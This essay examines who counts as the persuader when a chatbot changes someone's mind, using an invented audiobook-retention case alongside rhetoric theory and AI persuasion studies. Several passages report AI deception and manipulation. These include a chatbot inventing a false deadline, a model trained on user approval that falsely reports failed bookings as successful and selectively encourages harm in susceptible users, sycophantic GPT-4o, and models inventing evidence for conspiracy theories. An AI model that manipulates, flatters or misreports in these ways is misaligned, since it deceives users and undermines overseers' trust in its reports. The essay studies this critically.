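# Who Is the Persuader When a Language Model Changes Someone's Mind?

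## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Rhetoric is the study of persuasive speech and writing. Its scholars use "rhetorical agency" to mean the capacity to bring about change through communication, and they have long disagreed about who or what has it. Chatbots have made this disagreement practical, because people who talk with them do change their minds. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people discuss political issues with 19 different language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's text. The participants' attitudes moved by around 10 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. It is harder to say who persuaded them. One company trains a model, and often another offers it to the public.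 The user writes half of the conversation, and the program that writes the other half may be incapable of intending to persuade anyone.

### An audiobook subscription

In an invented case, a woman pays £12 a month for audiobooks but has hardly listened to one since the summer. She asks the chatbot on the company's website whether she should cancel. In its short, friendly reply, she reads that she has six unused credits, each good for one book, and will lose them if she leaves. She also reads that the next two novels in a series she follows come out in the spring and that her plan covers them. The reply ends with an offer of half price for six months if she accepts tonight, which she does.

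The credits and the novels are real and relevant to her decision. A friend who knew the terms might have mentioned both. The deadline is false, because the company gives half price to any customer who talks about leaving, on any day. Suppose also that nobody at the company wrote the sentence about tonight, and that the woman cannot tell afterwards which of the three points led to her decision.

Four parties are involved. The developer is the company that trained the model. The deployer is the audiobook company, which pays for access to the model and uses it for its own purpose of keeping subscribers. The user is the woman. The model is the trained program itself, while the chatbot is the model together with the website and instructions around it. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but businesses that want a customer-service chatbot mostly rent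 another company's model.

The reply came about in four steps, two of them long before the woman arrived.

1. In pretraining, the developer ran the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjusted its internal numbers, over and over, so that it became better at predicting the next fragment of a word. Nobody taught it to sell anything at this stage. But the text included a great deal of sales copy, where discounts and deadlines usually turn up together.
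2. In post-training, the developer shaped how the model behaves in conversation. Typically a developer supplies examples of good replies, then has people or other models grade fresh ones, and adjusts the numbers again so that replies of the better-graded sort become more likely. Much of a chatbot's politeness comes from this stage, and so does much of whatever resistance it has to stating falsehoods.
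3. The deployer wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. The audiobook company's prompt sets out the plans and prices, describes the half-price offer, and asks for a warm manner and for every reasonable effort to keep the customer. It contains no deadline. The company's software also adds the details of the woman's account.
4. The user typed her question. Software joined the system prompt, the account details and her message into one long text, and the model calculated how probable each possible next fragment was. The software picked one, added it to the text and repeated the process until the reply was complete.

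So "tonight" appeared because it was a likely continuation of the text before it. The model picks words partly by chance, so the same question on another evening might have produced an honest reply. A different system prompt, stricter post-training, or a user who had asked only how to cancel might also have prevented the false deadline. The sentence had several causes, each of which made a difference.

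### Persuasion and manipulation

The word "persuasion" has a narrow use and a broad one. Simon uses it narrowly, to mean changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which bypasses that process through deception. In the broad use, persuasion means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. The broad use suits the question of who the persuader is, because somebody or something changed the woman's mind even if it did so unfairly, and the answer should not depend on settling the ethics first.

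Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, for instance by deception, by a hidden aim or by exploiting a weakness. Philosophers dispute whether it has to be intended. The point about the credits works through the woman's reasoning. She can check her balance, ask herself whether she would ever use six more books, and decide that she would not. The deadline works partly by preventing such a check, because someone who believes an offer ends tonight has a reason to stop thinking about it. A single reply can therefore contain both kinds of influence, which makes it awkward to label a whole conversation, let alone a whole model, as one or the other.

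The two are also hard to tell apart by their results. If the woman had stayed only for the credits, the false deadline would still have wronged her, but it would not have been why she stayed. Her decision and the company's record of it look the same whether or not the deadline influenced her.

### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue over who is responsible for the deadline may mean different things by "responsible". In the weakest sense, the causal one, a party is responsible if its contribution made a difference to what happened. That includes the woman, because she asked, and people nobody would blame, such as the copywriters whose old advertisements went into the training text.

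On the usual view, a party deserves blame only if it also knew, or ought to have known, what it was doing and could have done otherwise. The copywriters clearly don't meet this condition. Whether the audiobook company meets it depends on what a careful business should expect when it tells a language model to make every reasonable effort to keep a customer.

Owing compensation in law is another separate matter, because the law sometimes makes a blameless party pay. An employer commonly has to pay for the harm a careless employee does at work, even if the employer hired carefully. The sum here is small (six months at half price come to £36), but the total would be large for a chatbot that handles a million such conversations a year.

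The remaining sense concerns the future. Somebody has the duty to make sure the false deadline does not appear again, and that duty tends to fall on whoever can change something. An engineer who joins the developer next year and is given the file of complaints may take on this duty, despite having had no part in what happened.

The four senses may well refer to four different parties, and in the audiobook case they probably do. Courts have faced this problem with human speakers and much graver harms. *The Great Chain of Being* (Miller, Walsh and colleagues, 2016), a manifesto on agency in science communication, begins with a trial in L'Aquila, Italy, where a court in 2012 convicted six seismologists and a public safety commissioner of manslaughter for failing to warn residents adequately of an earthquake that killed hundreds. An appeal court cleared the seismologists two years later. The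 charge concerned what the defendants had communicated and what people did as a result. Miller and colleagues ask how anyone can do justice when the agency behind a disaster lies with specialists, bureaucracies, computer models, instruments, media and citizens together. The audiobook case involves fewer parties but raises the same kind of difficulty.

### Aristotle's three means of persuasion

In the *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle gives the oldest list of possible sources of persuasive power. He defines rhetoric as an ability to find the available means of persuasion in a given case, and he names three that a speaker supplies through the speech itself. The first is the speaker's character as the speech displays it, because audiences believe people who seem sensible and well-meaning towards them. The second is the audience's feelings, because people judge differently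 when they are angry or afraid from when they are calm. The third is the argument, which persuades by proving something or seeming to prove it.

The chatbot's reply contains all three. The credits and the coming novels are argument. The deadline is also presented as an argument, but it persuades mostly through feeling, because she may worry a little about losing a bargain. Character comes through in the chatbot's friendly manner and easy command of her account. Aristotle insisted that this kind of trust should come from what the speaker says and not from an existing reputation, and a chatbot nobody has heard of can do quite well by that standard.

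He also distinguished proofs that a speaker uses but does not invent, such as contracts and the testimony of witnesses. The rule that credits lapse on cancellation is one of these proofs. It was already in the terms of service, so some of the reply's persuasive power came from a document that the company's lawyers drafted.

Aristotle assumed that one person does all the persuading. The orator has the character, judges the mood of the crowd, composes the argument and answers for the result. With the chatbot, no individual did all of this. The developer's post-training produced the manner, the deployer supplied the terms and the aim, and the model put the sentences together.

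### How rhetoric scholars came to doubt the single speaker

Rhetoric scholars had begun to question the idea of a single speaker well before chatbots raised the problem. McIntyre (2015), in *Agency Matters*, summarizes the change. The Western tradition used to be about what the Roman teacher Quintilian called "a good man speaking well". In the 1980s and 1990s, feminist historians, including Barbara Biesecker and Susan Jarratt, objected that this formula wrote women out of the history of rhetoric and misdescribed persuasion in Greece and Rome, which was largely communal. Other theorists went further and doubted that anyone had ever been the independent author of their own words. A speaker learns language, values and arguments from other people, and on this view is as much a product of them as a user of them.

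The doubts came to a head at the first conference of the newly formed Alliance of Rhetoric Societies, held in Evanston, Illinois, from 11 to 14 September 2003, according to *Beth Hewett's Experience at ARS*. Michael Leff reports in *The ARS Conference* that about 150 people came, and that most had written a short position paper on one of four questions the organisers had chosen. The first question was how scholars ought to understand rhetorical agency.

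Cheryl Geisler's report on that discussion was the lead article in *Rhetoric Society Quarterly*, volume 34, number 3 (2004). *The First Shot of the Geisler and Lundbeg/Gunn Debate on Agency* (Serfling, 2011) summarises it. The participants agreed to define agency as "the capacity of the rhetor to act", where a rhetor is a speaker, the party that addresses an audience in order to move it. They also agreed that recent theory had made it necessary to re-examine the idea, but they disagreed about whether anybody has this capacity. Some, including Joshua Gunn, held that agency is an illusion and that rhetoric scholars should face up to their own irrelevance. Geisler reported this view and argued against it. She asked what a teacher of rhetoric is teaching students if they cannot act through speech, and she feared that the idea of illusory agency would leave nobody with any meaningful responsibility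 to act.

Gunn and Christian Lundberg thought the report unfair. In *Ouija Board, Are There Any Communications?* (Lundberg and Gunn, 2005), they accuse Geisler of attributing to the conference a "postmodernism" that nobody there had defended, and of treating being a subject and having agency as the same thing. A subject is a self with a point of view, while agency is a matter of what gets done. If either can exist without the other, a person may be fully a self and change nothing. A change may also happen without any one self having produced it, which is the possibility that matters for chatbots.

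Lundberg and Gunn illustrate this with the Ouija board, a board printed with letters on which several players rest their fingers on a pointer that moves to spell out messages. According to Serfling (2011), *And the Debate Goes On*, the point of the comparison is that an onlooker cannot tell who is moving the pointer. It may be any of the players or, for believers, a spirit, and agency might likewise lie with any of several candidates. The board also suggests reversing the usual way of talking about agency. We say that a speaker possesses agency, but at a séance the medium is possessed. Perhaps, then, agency possesses the agent, in that language, habit and circumstance take hold of a person through whom things then get said. Lundberg and Gunn call their position a negative theology of the subject, after the religious tradition that describes God only by what God is not. They recommend staying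 uncertain about the agent, but do not think scholars must therefore stop work.

I think the Ouija board is a more useful image under its usual scientific explanation than it would be if it were haunted. The players move the pointer themselves, with small muscular movements they are unaware of. They cause the message, but none of them intends it or can honestly claim it. The false deadline is rather similar. People at two companies made choices that together produced it, and all of them could truthfully say they never meant to.

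Geisler (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal, directly after the attack. *Teaching the Post-Modern Rhetor* accepts the Ouija board analogy and asks what a player should do. Teachers may never know how the results in their classrooms relate to what they intended, but they still have plenty of work to do in helping students first to engage with rhetoric and then to take part in it. Like every other rhetor, they also have to reckon with the costs of "walking away from the game". This reply does not refute Lundberg and Gunn, since it leaves open who moves the pointer, but it separates two questions that the quarrel had confused. A speaker who cannot trace an outcome to an intention can still have obligations about how to play. An audiobook company that cannot explain why its chatbot invented a deadline is in roughly that position.

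Geisler's worry about responsibility persists. Moreland (2017) observes in *Authorship*, a dissertation on people who write in digital networks, that theories spreading agency across people, texts and machines have made it hard to explain how an individual can be responsible for anything. In practice, though, teachers who catch a student plagiarising still want to know what the student intended.

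Theorists also have not settled on a replacement for the single speaker. Miller (2007), in *What Can Automation Tell Us About Agency?*, treats agency as a property of the rhetorical event. Speaker and audience generate it by each taking the other for an agent. Kennedy (2016), in *Textual Curation*, a study of encyclopedias that includes Wikipedia's automated editing programs, describes agency as "possessed by no single actor" and as arising from the friction between people and machines working on the same text. Belikian (2017), in *Rhetorical Agency*, complains that Aristotle's successors have only changed where they locate rhetoric's power, and gives an example from conversation. When a dentist asked how Barack Obama's speaking style could have got him elected, Belikian replied that style had little to do with it, and that Obama had invoked ideals the public already held. This answer located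 the power in what the orator and the voters shared instead of in the orator, and Belikian later came to think that it, too, left a good deal out.

For the woman with the audiobooks there are five places to look:

- The persuader may be the developer and the deployer, whose decisions about training and instructions stand behind every word the chatbot produces.
- It may be the model, which put together these particular reasons for this particular customer when no human being was choosing them.
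- The power may lie in the message and its delivery, so that the same words at the same moment would have kept her whoever or whatever had produced them.
- It may lie with the woman herself, who weighed the reasons, supplied the worry about missing out and treated the chatbot as someone worth answering.
- Or it may belong to the whole network of people, machines and platforms, and to no member of it taken alone.

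## The developer and the deployer as speakers

One simple way to look for the persuader is to ask who wanted the outcome. The audiobook company wanted the woman to stay, wrote that into its system prompt and rented a model to act on it. The developer had other aims, including a polite and useful product, and trained the model accordingly. On this account, the sentences on the woman's screen belong to whoever chose the aims behind them, much as the words on a billboard belong to the advertiser. The account appeals to anyone who wants somebody held responsible for the result. It identifies people and companies, who can certainly intend things, and it works whether or not a model has aims of its own.

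### Bitzer and Vatz on who makes the situation

An influential theory in rhetoric puts much less weight on anyone's aims. Lloyd Bitzer argued in *The Rhetorical Situation* (1968) that a situation calls speech into existence, as a question calls for an answer. The situation must contain what he called an exigence, "an imperfection marked by urgency" that speech could help to correct. Winter is not an example, because speech cannot change it. The situation also needs an audience able to bring about the change, and it includes constraints, such as beliefs, documents, facts and motives, that influence the audience's decision.

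Bitzer's best example is the assassination of President Kennedy. Anyone who knew of the killing could predict that news reports would follow, then explanations, eulogies and assurances that power would pass in an orderly way. Bitzer reasoned that if the event allows such a prediction, the speakers' intentions cannot be the source of what they said, because the event determined those intentions too.

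The theory describes a language model fairly well. In the audiobook case, the model received a text and calculated what would probably come next, and anyone who knew the text could have predicted roughly what it would reply. If that were a complete account, the false deadline would have come from the situation, and the company would only have installed something that responds to situations.

Richard Vatz's *The Myth of the Rhetorical Situation* (1973) reversed the theory. Vatz argued that events have no inherent meaning and that the facts about them are endless. A speaker selects some of these facts, which makes them salient, or prominent in the audience's mind, and then describes them in words that already carry a judgement. Soviet missiles in Cuba became a crisis in 1962 because President Kennedy announced one on national television. The prospect of a Soviet submarine base there in 1970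 did not become a crisis, because President Nixon chose not to treat it as one. As for the eulogies, they were predictable because the ritual was so well established.

Vatz concluded from this that speakers must answer for what they choose to make salient, a choice that "clearly increases the rhetor's moral responsibility". If situations dictated speech instead, a critic could ask only whether the speaker understood the situation correctly. Vatz extended this responsibility to silence, arguing that journalists who choose not to investigate corruption may be culpable.

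Vatz goes too far in giving the facts almost no role. There were missiles in Cuba, and the woman does have six credits. But his side of the argument is stronger for chatbots, because even if the reply was only a fitting response to its situation, the deployer wrote much of that situation. The woman brought one exigence to the conversation, that she was wasting £12 a month. The system prompt supplied a different one, that a customer was about to leave, and allowed the model to offer a discount. The company could as easily have instructed the chatbot to mention how long it had been since she last listened to a book.

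### The zero persona

Vatz had in mind a president or an editor, who both selects the facts and addresses the audience. The people who select on a chatbot's behalf never appear before its audience. *Towards an Ethos of Machines* (Hinton, 2025) uses the term "zero persona" for the attitudes, intentions and choices behind a machine's speech. The term extends a series used by rhetoric scholars, in which the first persona is the author as the text presents them, the second is the listener the text implies, and the third is the wider audience, especially the people the text ignores or excludes. The zero persona covers programmers, executives, owners and operators, and above all the decisions they make in alignment, the part of a model's training meant to give it acceptable values.

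The idea adds to Vatz's account of selection, because the zero persona selects the speaker as well as the facts. Hinton gives the example of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The director, Stanley Kubrick, wanted a sincere, intelligent and disarming voice. He rejected one actor as too colloquially American and chose Douglas Rain, whose delivery was flat and calm. Audiences take the calm for HAL's character. A chatbot whose friendliness wins someone's trust is persuading through character, as Aristotle described, but some of the credit belongs to the people who decided months earlier how friendly it should be.

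Hinton also expects users to forget these people. A carmaker's reputation means little to someone who has driven the car for years, and the developer's reputation will probably fade in the same way for someone who has used its chatbot for a long time. People ordinarily protect themselves from a salesman by remembering who pays him. A user who has stopped thinking about the company behind the chatbot has lost that protection, though the company still influences the replies as much as before.

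The concept has two weaknesses. First, it groups the developer with the deployer, although they may want different things. The audiobook company wants to keep subscribers, whereas the developer has a thousand other clients and good reason to avoid a reputation for selling a model that lies to customers. Second, Hinton admits to not knowing how much the zero persona controls what a machine produces. The degree of control depends on how an aim gets into a model's speech.

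### Three routes for an aim

The most direct way to make a model persuade people is to state that aim in its instructions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reproduces a system prompt in which researchers told a model that its goal was "to very effectively persuade users" to give up conspiracy theories and misinformation, through thoughtful, evidence-based dialogue. The researchers also listed claims from both political sides that the model should expect to encounter, and told it to encourage people to check their sources. Anyone who reads this prompt can tell who wanted to persuade users and of what, but users of commercial chatbots seldom get to see the system prompt.

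Developers can also put an aim into the rewards they use in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several of the reward signals the company uses to grade ChatGPT's replies in training: whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models), and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts. Those weights reflect an aim, but it is rather hard to read from them, since they don't spell out how far the model should put pleasing people ahead of informing them.

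Sometimes the rewards used in training give a model an aim that nobody specified. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) describes an experiment that trained a small model to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and at the start behaved well in nearly every setting. Each round collected conversations and ratings, then trained the model on them.

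Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the simulated users gave poor ratings when they heard about the failure. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of these users susceptible, the model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encouraged only them, giving everyone else proper advice.

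On standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the trained models often scored no worse than before. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the harm only a little but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

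A real case followed about five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. In its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

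In its fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Nobody at OpenAI had wanted a sycophantic model, and the company's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the company had decided to reward approval. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its existing tests looked good, and the people who tried the new version liked it, so the company decided to launch. It later called this "the wrong call", accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow behavioural problems to block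 a launch. In Vatz's terms, the company chose to treat the ratings as the salient evidence.

### Changing the aim and keeping the model

If the people who choose the aim are the persuaders, changing only the aim should change what an audience comes to believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The two system prompts were identical except for the side they assigned. In three of the experiments, both prompts also allowed the model to invent evidence.

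Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again. The table gives the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue only accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
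| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Every participant had a persuasive conversation, but in earlier work with the same method, people who talked to a chatbot about something else showed almost no change. With standard GPT-4o, then, the choice of side made a difference of roughly 25 points between otherwise similar people. Participants could not easily tell that somebody had made this choice, since in the first two experiments they judged the promoting and debunking chatbots about equally unbiased.

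For the third row, Costello and colleagues withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims among its arguments for conspiracy theories dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the gain in belief fell by about two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model did not really try, and it often ended up arguing against the theory. When it did try, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction, largely because it paltered, or used true statements to create a false impression. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and did not preregister this experiment.

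The table omits GPT-5.2, which received the same instructions as the last three models but mostly did not follow them. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. The model presumably departed from the deployer's aim because of decisions at OpenAI, although the experiment cannot show which ones. A deployer can speak through a model only as far as the developer's training allows. So if the speaker is whoever chose the aim, there are usually two speakers, and the developer can overrule the deployer. The result also limits what the experiments prove, because the effect on people's beliefs depended on the model as well as on the aim it was given.

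Costello and colleagues told the model in some detail how to argue, but a smaller trial suggests that a deployer may not need to. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One version of the assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. Another had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a harmful option. A third had the same hidden objective and a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

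In the financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option 28.3% of the time with the neutral assistant, 61.4% with the hidden-objective assistant, and 59.6% with the assistant that had both a hidden objective and tactics. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden objective, but the conclusion is the same.) In the emotional decisions, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, although in the financial decisions 28.9% of those whose assistant also used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the hidden objective alone.

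The list of tactics therefore made no measurable difference to how often people switched, and it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. The trial was small and nobody risked real money. It also had no assistant that declared its objective openly, so it cannot separate the effect of hiding an aim from the effect of having one. Still, the result matters for the audiobook company, whose prompt contained an aim but no deadline. If the aim alone was enough, a deployer has a weak defence in saying that it never told the chatbot to pressure anyone, even if that is true.

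### Campaign texting in 2026

Political campaigns in the United States have become deployers on a large scale. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes the usual arrangement before the midterm elections. A person writes and sends the first text message, and the model takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the firms that sell this service, worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. Another, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million messages in the year to July and held more than 20,000 conversations, some lasting hours.

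According to CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026), campaigns load the models with material they have approved and instruct them how to engage voters, sometimes with the explicit aim of changing their minds. One of the candidates, Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wants to block data centres that lack local support. He said that adopting the chatbots was probably the hardest decision of his campaign. Despite his distaste for the tool, he chose its purpose and his team chose the material, so it is difficult to see who else could be the speaker when a voter gets a text that argues for him.

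Other cases involve more parties. Deseret News (2026) reports that in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, Convos messaged more than a million voters and held over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. It had trained its product on the voting history and policy positions of Chris Taylor, who won easily, though the margin doesn't show what the texts contributed. Convos's client was a political action committee, Defend Our Courts, not Taylor. The committee chose the aim and Convos turned it into instructions, so "deployer" covers at least these two parties. Another company may well have trained the underlying model, and the views presented to voters were Taylor's.

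Stefanie Party of Cleveland, Ohio, who gets up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even with a helpful chatbot she would have "no idea who's on the other side". A co-founder of Convos told the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, in *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, that some people have longer conversations once they know they are texting an AI agent, and that the firm is not trying to deceive anyone. A few states require senders to disclose that the agent is an AI, but this tells voters only that the first persona is a machine. It does not identify the zero persona, which was Party's complaint.

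### Answering for a policy

The main objection to treating developers and deployers as the speakers is that they cannot foresee particular sentences. Nobody at the audiobook company had imagined an offer that ended tonight. Looking back on the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI rightly wrote, "We can't predict every issue". It seems odd to call someone the speaker of a sentence they never thought of or saw.

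However, people often do this with human deputies. A politician who delivers a ghostwriter's speech is its speaker, even if the ghostwriter wrote every good line. A shop owner who pays assistants by the number of customers they talk out of leaving cannot know which lies they will tell, but is still responsible for an arrangement that rewards lying. To be responsible for a policy, an employer needs to foresee only the kind of sentence it will produce. Vendors of campaign chatbots also compare their products to human workers. One told Javaid that he offers campaigns "a trained AI employee", and the chief executive of Convos called his product the greatest volunteer a campaign had ever had.

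Experiments have made a model's manipulation and false claims easier to foresee. Since Sabour and colleagues published their trial, a business that gives an assistant an objective at odds with the customer's interests has had reason to expect the assistant to manipulate, even if it isn't told to. Costello and colleagues found that telling the model in its prompt to be accurate removed most of the false claims. A deployer who omits such a simple precaution ought to know the risk, and that is one of the usual conditions for blame.

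The reply is weaker when the deployer has little chance to approve the words first. A ghostwriter's client reads the speech before giving it, and so adopts every sentence. Convos promises answers within 30 seconds, in any language, which hardly leaves a candidate time to approve them. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win organises and raises funds for progressive causes, warned Javaid that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice. A campaign may be to blame for taking that risk, but it has not endorsed the words as a politician endorses a speech. It can still be compared to an employer, but not to a ghostwriter's client.

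Employers can usually find out what their own policy is by reading the staff handbook and looking at how they pay people. This can be harder for developers. OpenAI's written policy opposed sycophancy while its rewards favoured it, and most of its tests did not reveal the conflict. But OpenAI had some warning, because testers had voiced doubts and Williams and colleagues had already published their warning about training on approval. A harder case would be a developer that ends up with a model like the one Williams and colleagues described, which mistreats 2% of users and behaves impeccably with everybody else. The developer could read hundreds of conversations with ordinary users and find nothing wrong. If it had taken every precaution known at the time, it would be hard to blame for the result, and the harm might fall into what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

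Even when both companies know their own policies, neither may know how the two will combine. An employer both trains and instructs its staff, but a chatbot's developer trains it and the deployer instructs it, often without seeing each other's work. Costello and colleagues gave four companies' models the same instructions to promote conspiracy theories, and the share of false claims ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5.2 to 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. A request to make every reasonable effort to keep a customer might likewise be harmless with one model and lead another to invent deadlines. The audiobook company could then say it had asked for nothing improper, and the developer could say it had never seen the request.

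Users can also choose aims, which complicates matters further. Hinton points out that a chatbot's audience helps create the speaker by asking for a certain tone or character within the limits its makers have set. Someone might ask a general-purpose chatbot for the strongest case for leaving her job, read it and resign, though neither the developer nor the deployer wanted her to. If the persuader is whoever chose the aim, she persuaded herself. People do talk themselves into things, but she may never have considered the arguments that moved her before, and no one at either company had considered them on her behalf.

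## The model as a speaker

The model is the remaining candidate for what selected the arguments. In the audiobook case, it picked two facts that suited the customer and added a deadline that nobody had given it. We would naturally say that the chatbot talked her into staying, but whether that is literally true depends partly on what a speaker needs to have in mind.

### Communicative intent

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known argument that a language model has nothing in mind at all. They were writing about GPT-3 and its predecessors, which mostly just continued whatever text they received. They argued that when people use language, they have something to convey, know roughly what they and the listener both take for granted, and keep track of what the listener is thinking. A model, in their view, has learned only which forms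 of words tend to follow which, so its text has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind it. Their reason was that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

They argued that the text's apparent meaning comes from the reader. People automatically form a partial picture of whoever wrote the words they read, even when nobody wrote them. If that is right, the woman imagined a helpful member of staff and then believed him.

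Hinton replies that this view of communication is asserted without argument. Defining communication as something humans do with each other excludes machines before anyone has examined them. The definition also awkwardly implies that a person who chats with a machine she believes is human is wrong to think she is communicating, even though her experience would be the same if she were right. Hinton accepts a broader sense of communication, which requires only that information enters circulation or that words produce thoughts and feelings in somebody.

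The reply addresses the definition but not the factual claims, which matter more here and are now outdated. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that models trained only on transcripts of a board game can learn to represent the state of the board. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to recognise the 2% of users who would welcome bad advice, which is hard to explain unless it had at least a crude model of its reader. The premise about training data is also out of date. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on text laid out as conversations, and the company also adjusts them according to how people rate their replies. A model trained this way has learned from the effects of its words on readers, even if nobody would call that sharing thoughts.

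This still doesn't establish intent. Bender (2024) put the point more cautiously in slides for a conference talk, saying that artificial agents have "at best limited capacity for communicative intent" and that some systems have none. Other scholars think rhetoric doesn't require intent. Reid (2020), in *Synthetic Speech and Negotiation*, argues that the speech of Siri, Apple's digital assistant, is a modest form of rhetorical action, but that this is no reason to attribute conscious thought to Siri.

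### Where a machine's credibility comes from

A speaker with nothing in mind can still be believable. Hinton sorts the sources of a machine's credibility, or ethos, into three groups: those machines share with people, those they borrow from people, and those unique to machines.

The shared factors mostly concern competence, such as access to the relevant facts and experience in using them. Audiences expect more competence from machines than from people. When Google launched its chatbot Bard with a mistaken claim about the James Webb telescope, its parent company's shares fell more than 7% in a day. Yet lawyers have kept filing documents that cite cases ChatGPT invented. Hinton's explanation is that people give less weight to warnings about a machine's reputation than to how credible it seems in the conversation itself. The audiobook chatbot was right about the woman's credits, which gave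 her good reason to trust it about credits, but she may well have extended that trust to the deadline.

The borrowed factors include accent, tone and apparent character. In a person these may be evidence of education or mood, but a machine's accent is no guide to its past. Reid describes how Apple's engineers make Siri's voice from 10 to 20 hours of recordings of a professional speaker, which software cuts into fragments and recombines. Any warmth a listener hears in it came from that speaker. Hinton considers any imitation of emotion to win trust "essentially a deceit", but accepts that an emotionless voice would be unpleasant and would keep reminding people that the machine does not understand their situation.

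Some factors apply only to machines, namely the reliability of the hardware and the intentions and competence of the makers, which is where the zero persona comes in. Much of a chatbot's ethos therefore belongs to other people. The model's best claim to be a persuader in its own right rests on the factors it shares with human speakers, because it found the facts that mattered to this customer and put them in order.

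### What it could mean for a model to intend something

Most people would want to know whether the chatbot meant to pressure her. "Meant to" could mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

An intention might be an inner plan. Carroll and colleagues define intent this way, as a process of reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed a stricter test based on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The audiobook chatbot had alternatives, and it could observe the result because the woman accepted in her next message. But nobody can tell from the transcript whether it foresaw that a deadline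 would work, or in what sense keeping a subscriber benefits it.

Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If that text included a remark that a deadline would stop her from thinking it over, the case for a plan would be strong. But OpenAI does not show these chains to users or to the businesses that rent its models, except possibly in summary, so the audiobook company could not check. A written chain may also not reflect everything that led to the answer.

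An intention might instead be a stable tendency to steer towards an outcome. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar proposal, which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose the company gave the same model a thousand customers who find deadlines off-putting. If the model switched to another tactic that kept them, it would be steering towards keeping customers, but if it carried on writing deadlines, it would only be imitating advertisements. Researchers can investigate this tendency more easily than an inner plan because they don't need access to the model's workings, but they can't establish it from a single conversation.

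The third possibility is that the intention belongs to a character. OpenAI writes that its models are designed to play one participant in a conversation, the assistant. An instruction to keep customers turns the assistant into something like a retention agent, and retention agents in the training text presumably invent deadlines quite often. The character intends to keep the woman as Iago intends to ruin Othello, whatever the actor may want. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a theatre audience knows it is watching a play, while the woman's conversation involved £36 of real money.

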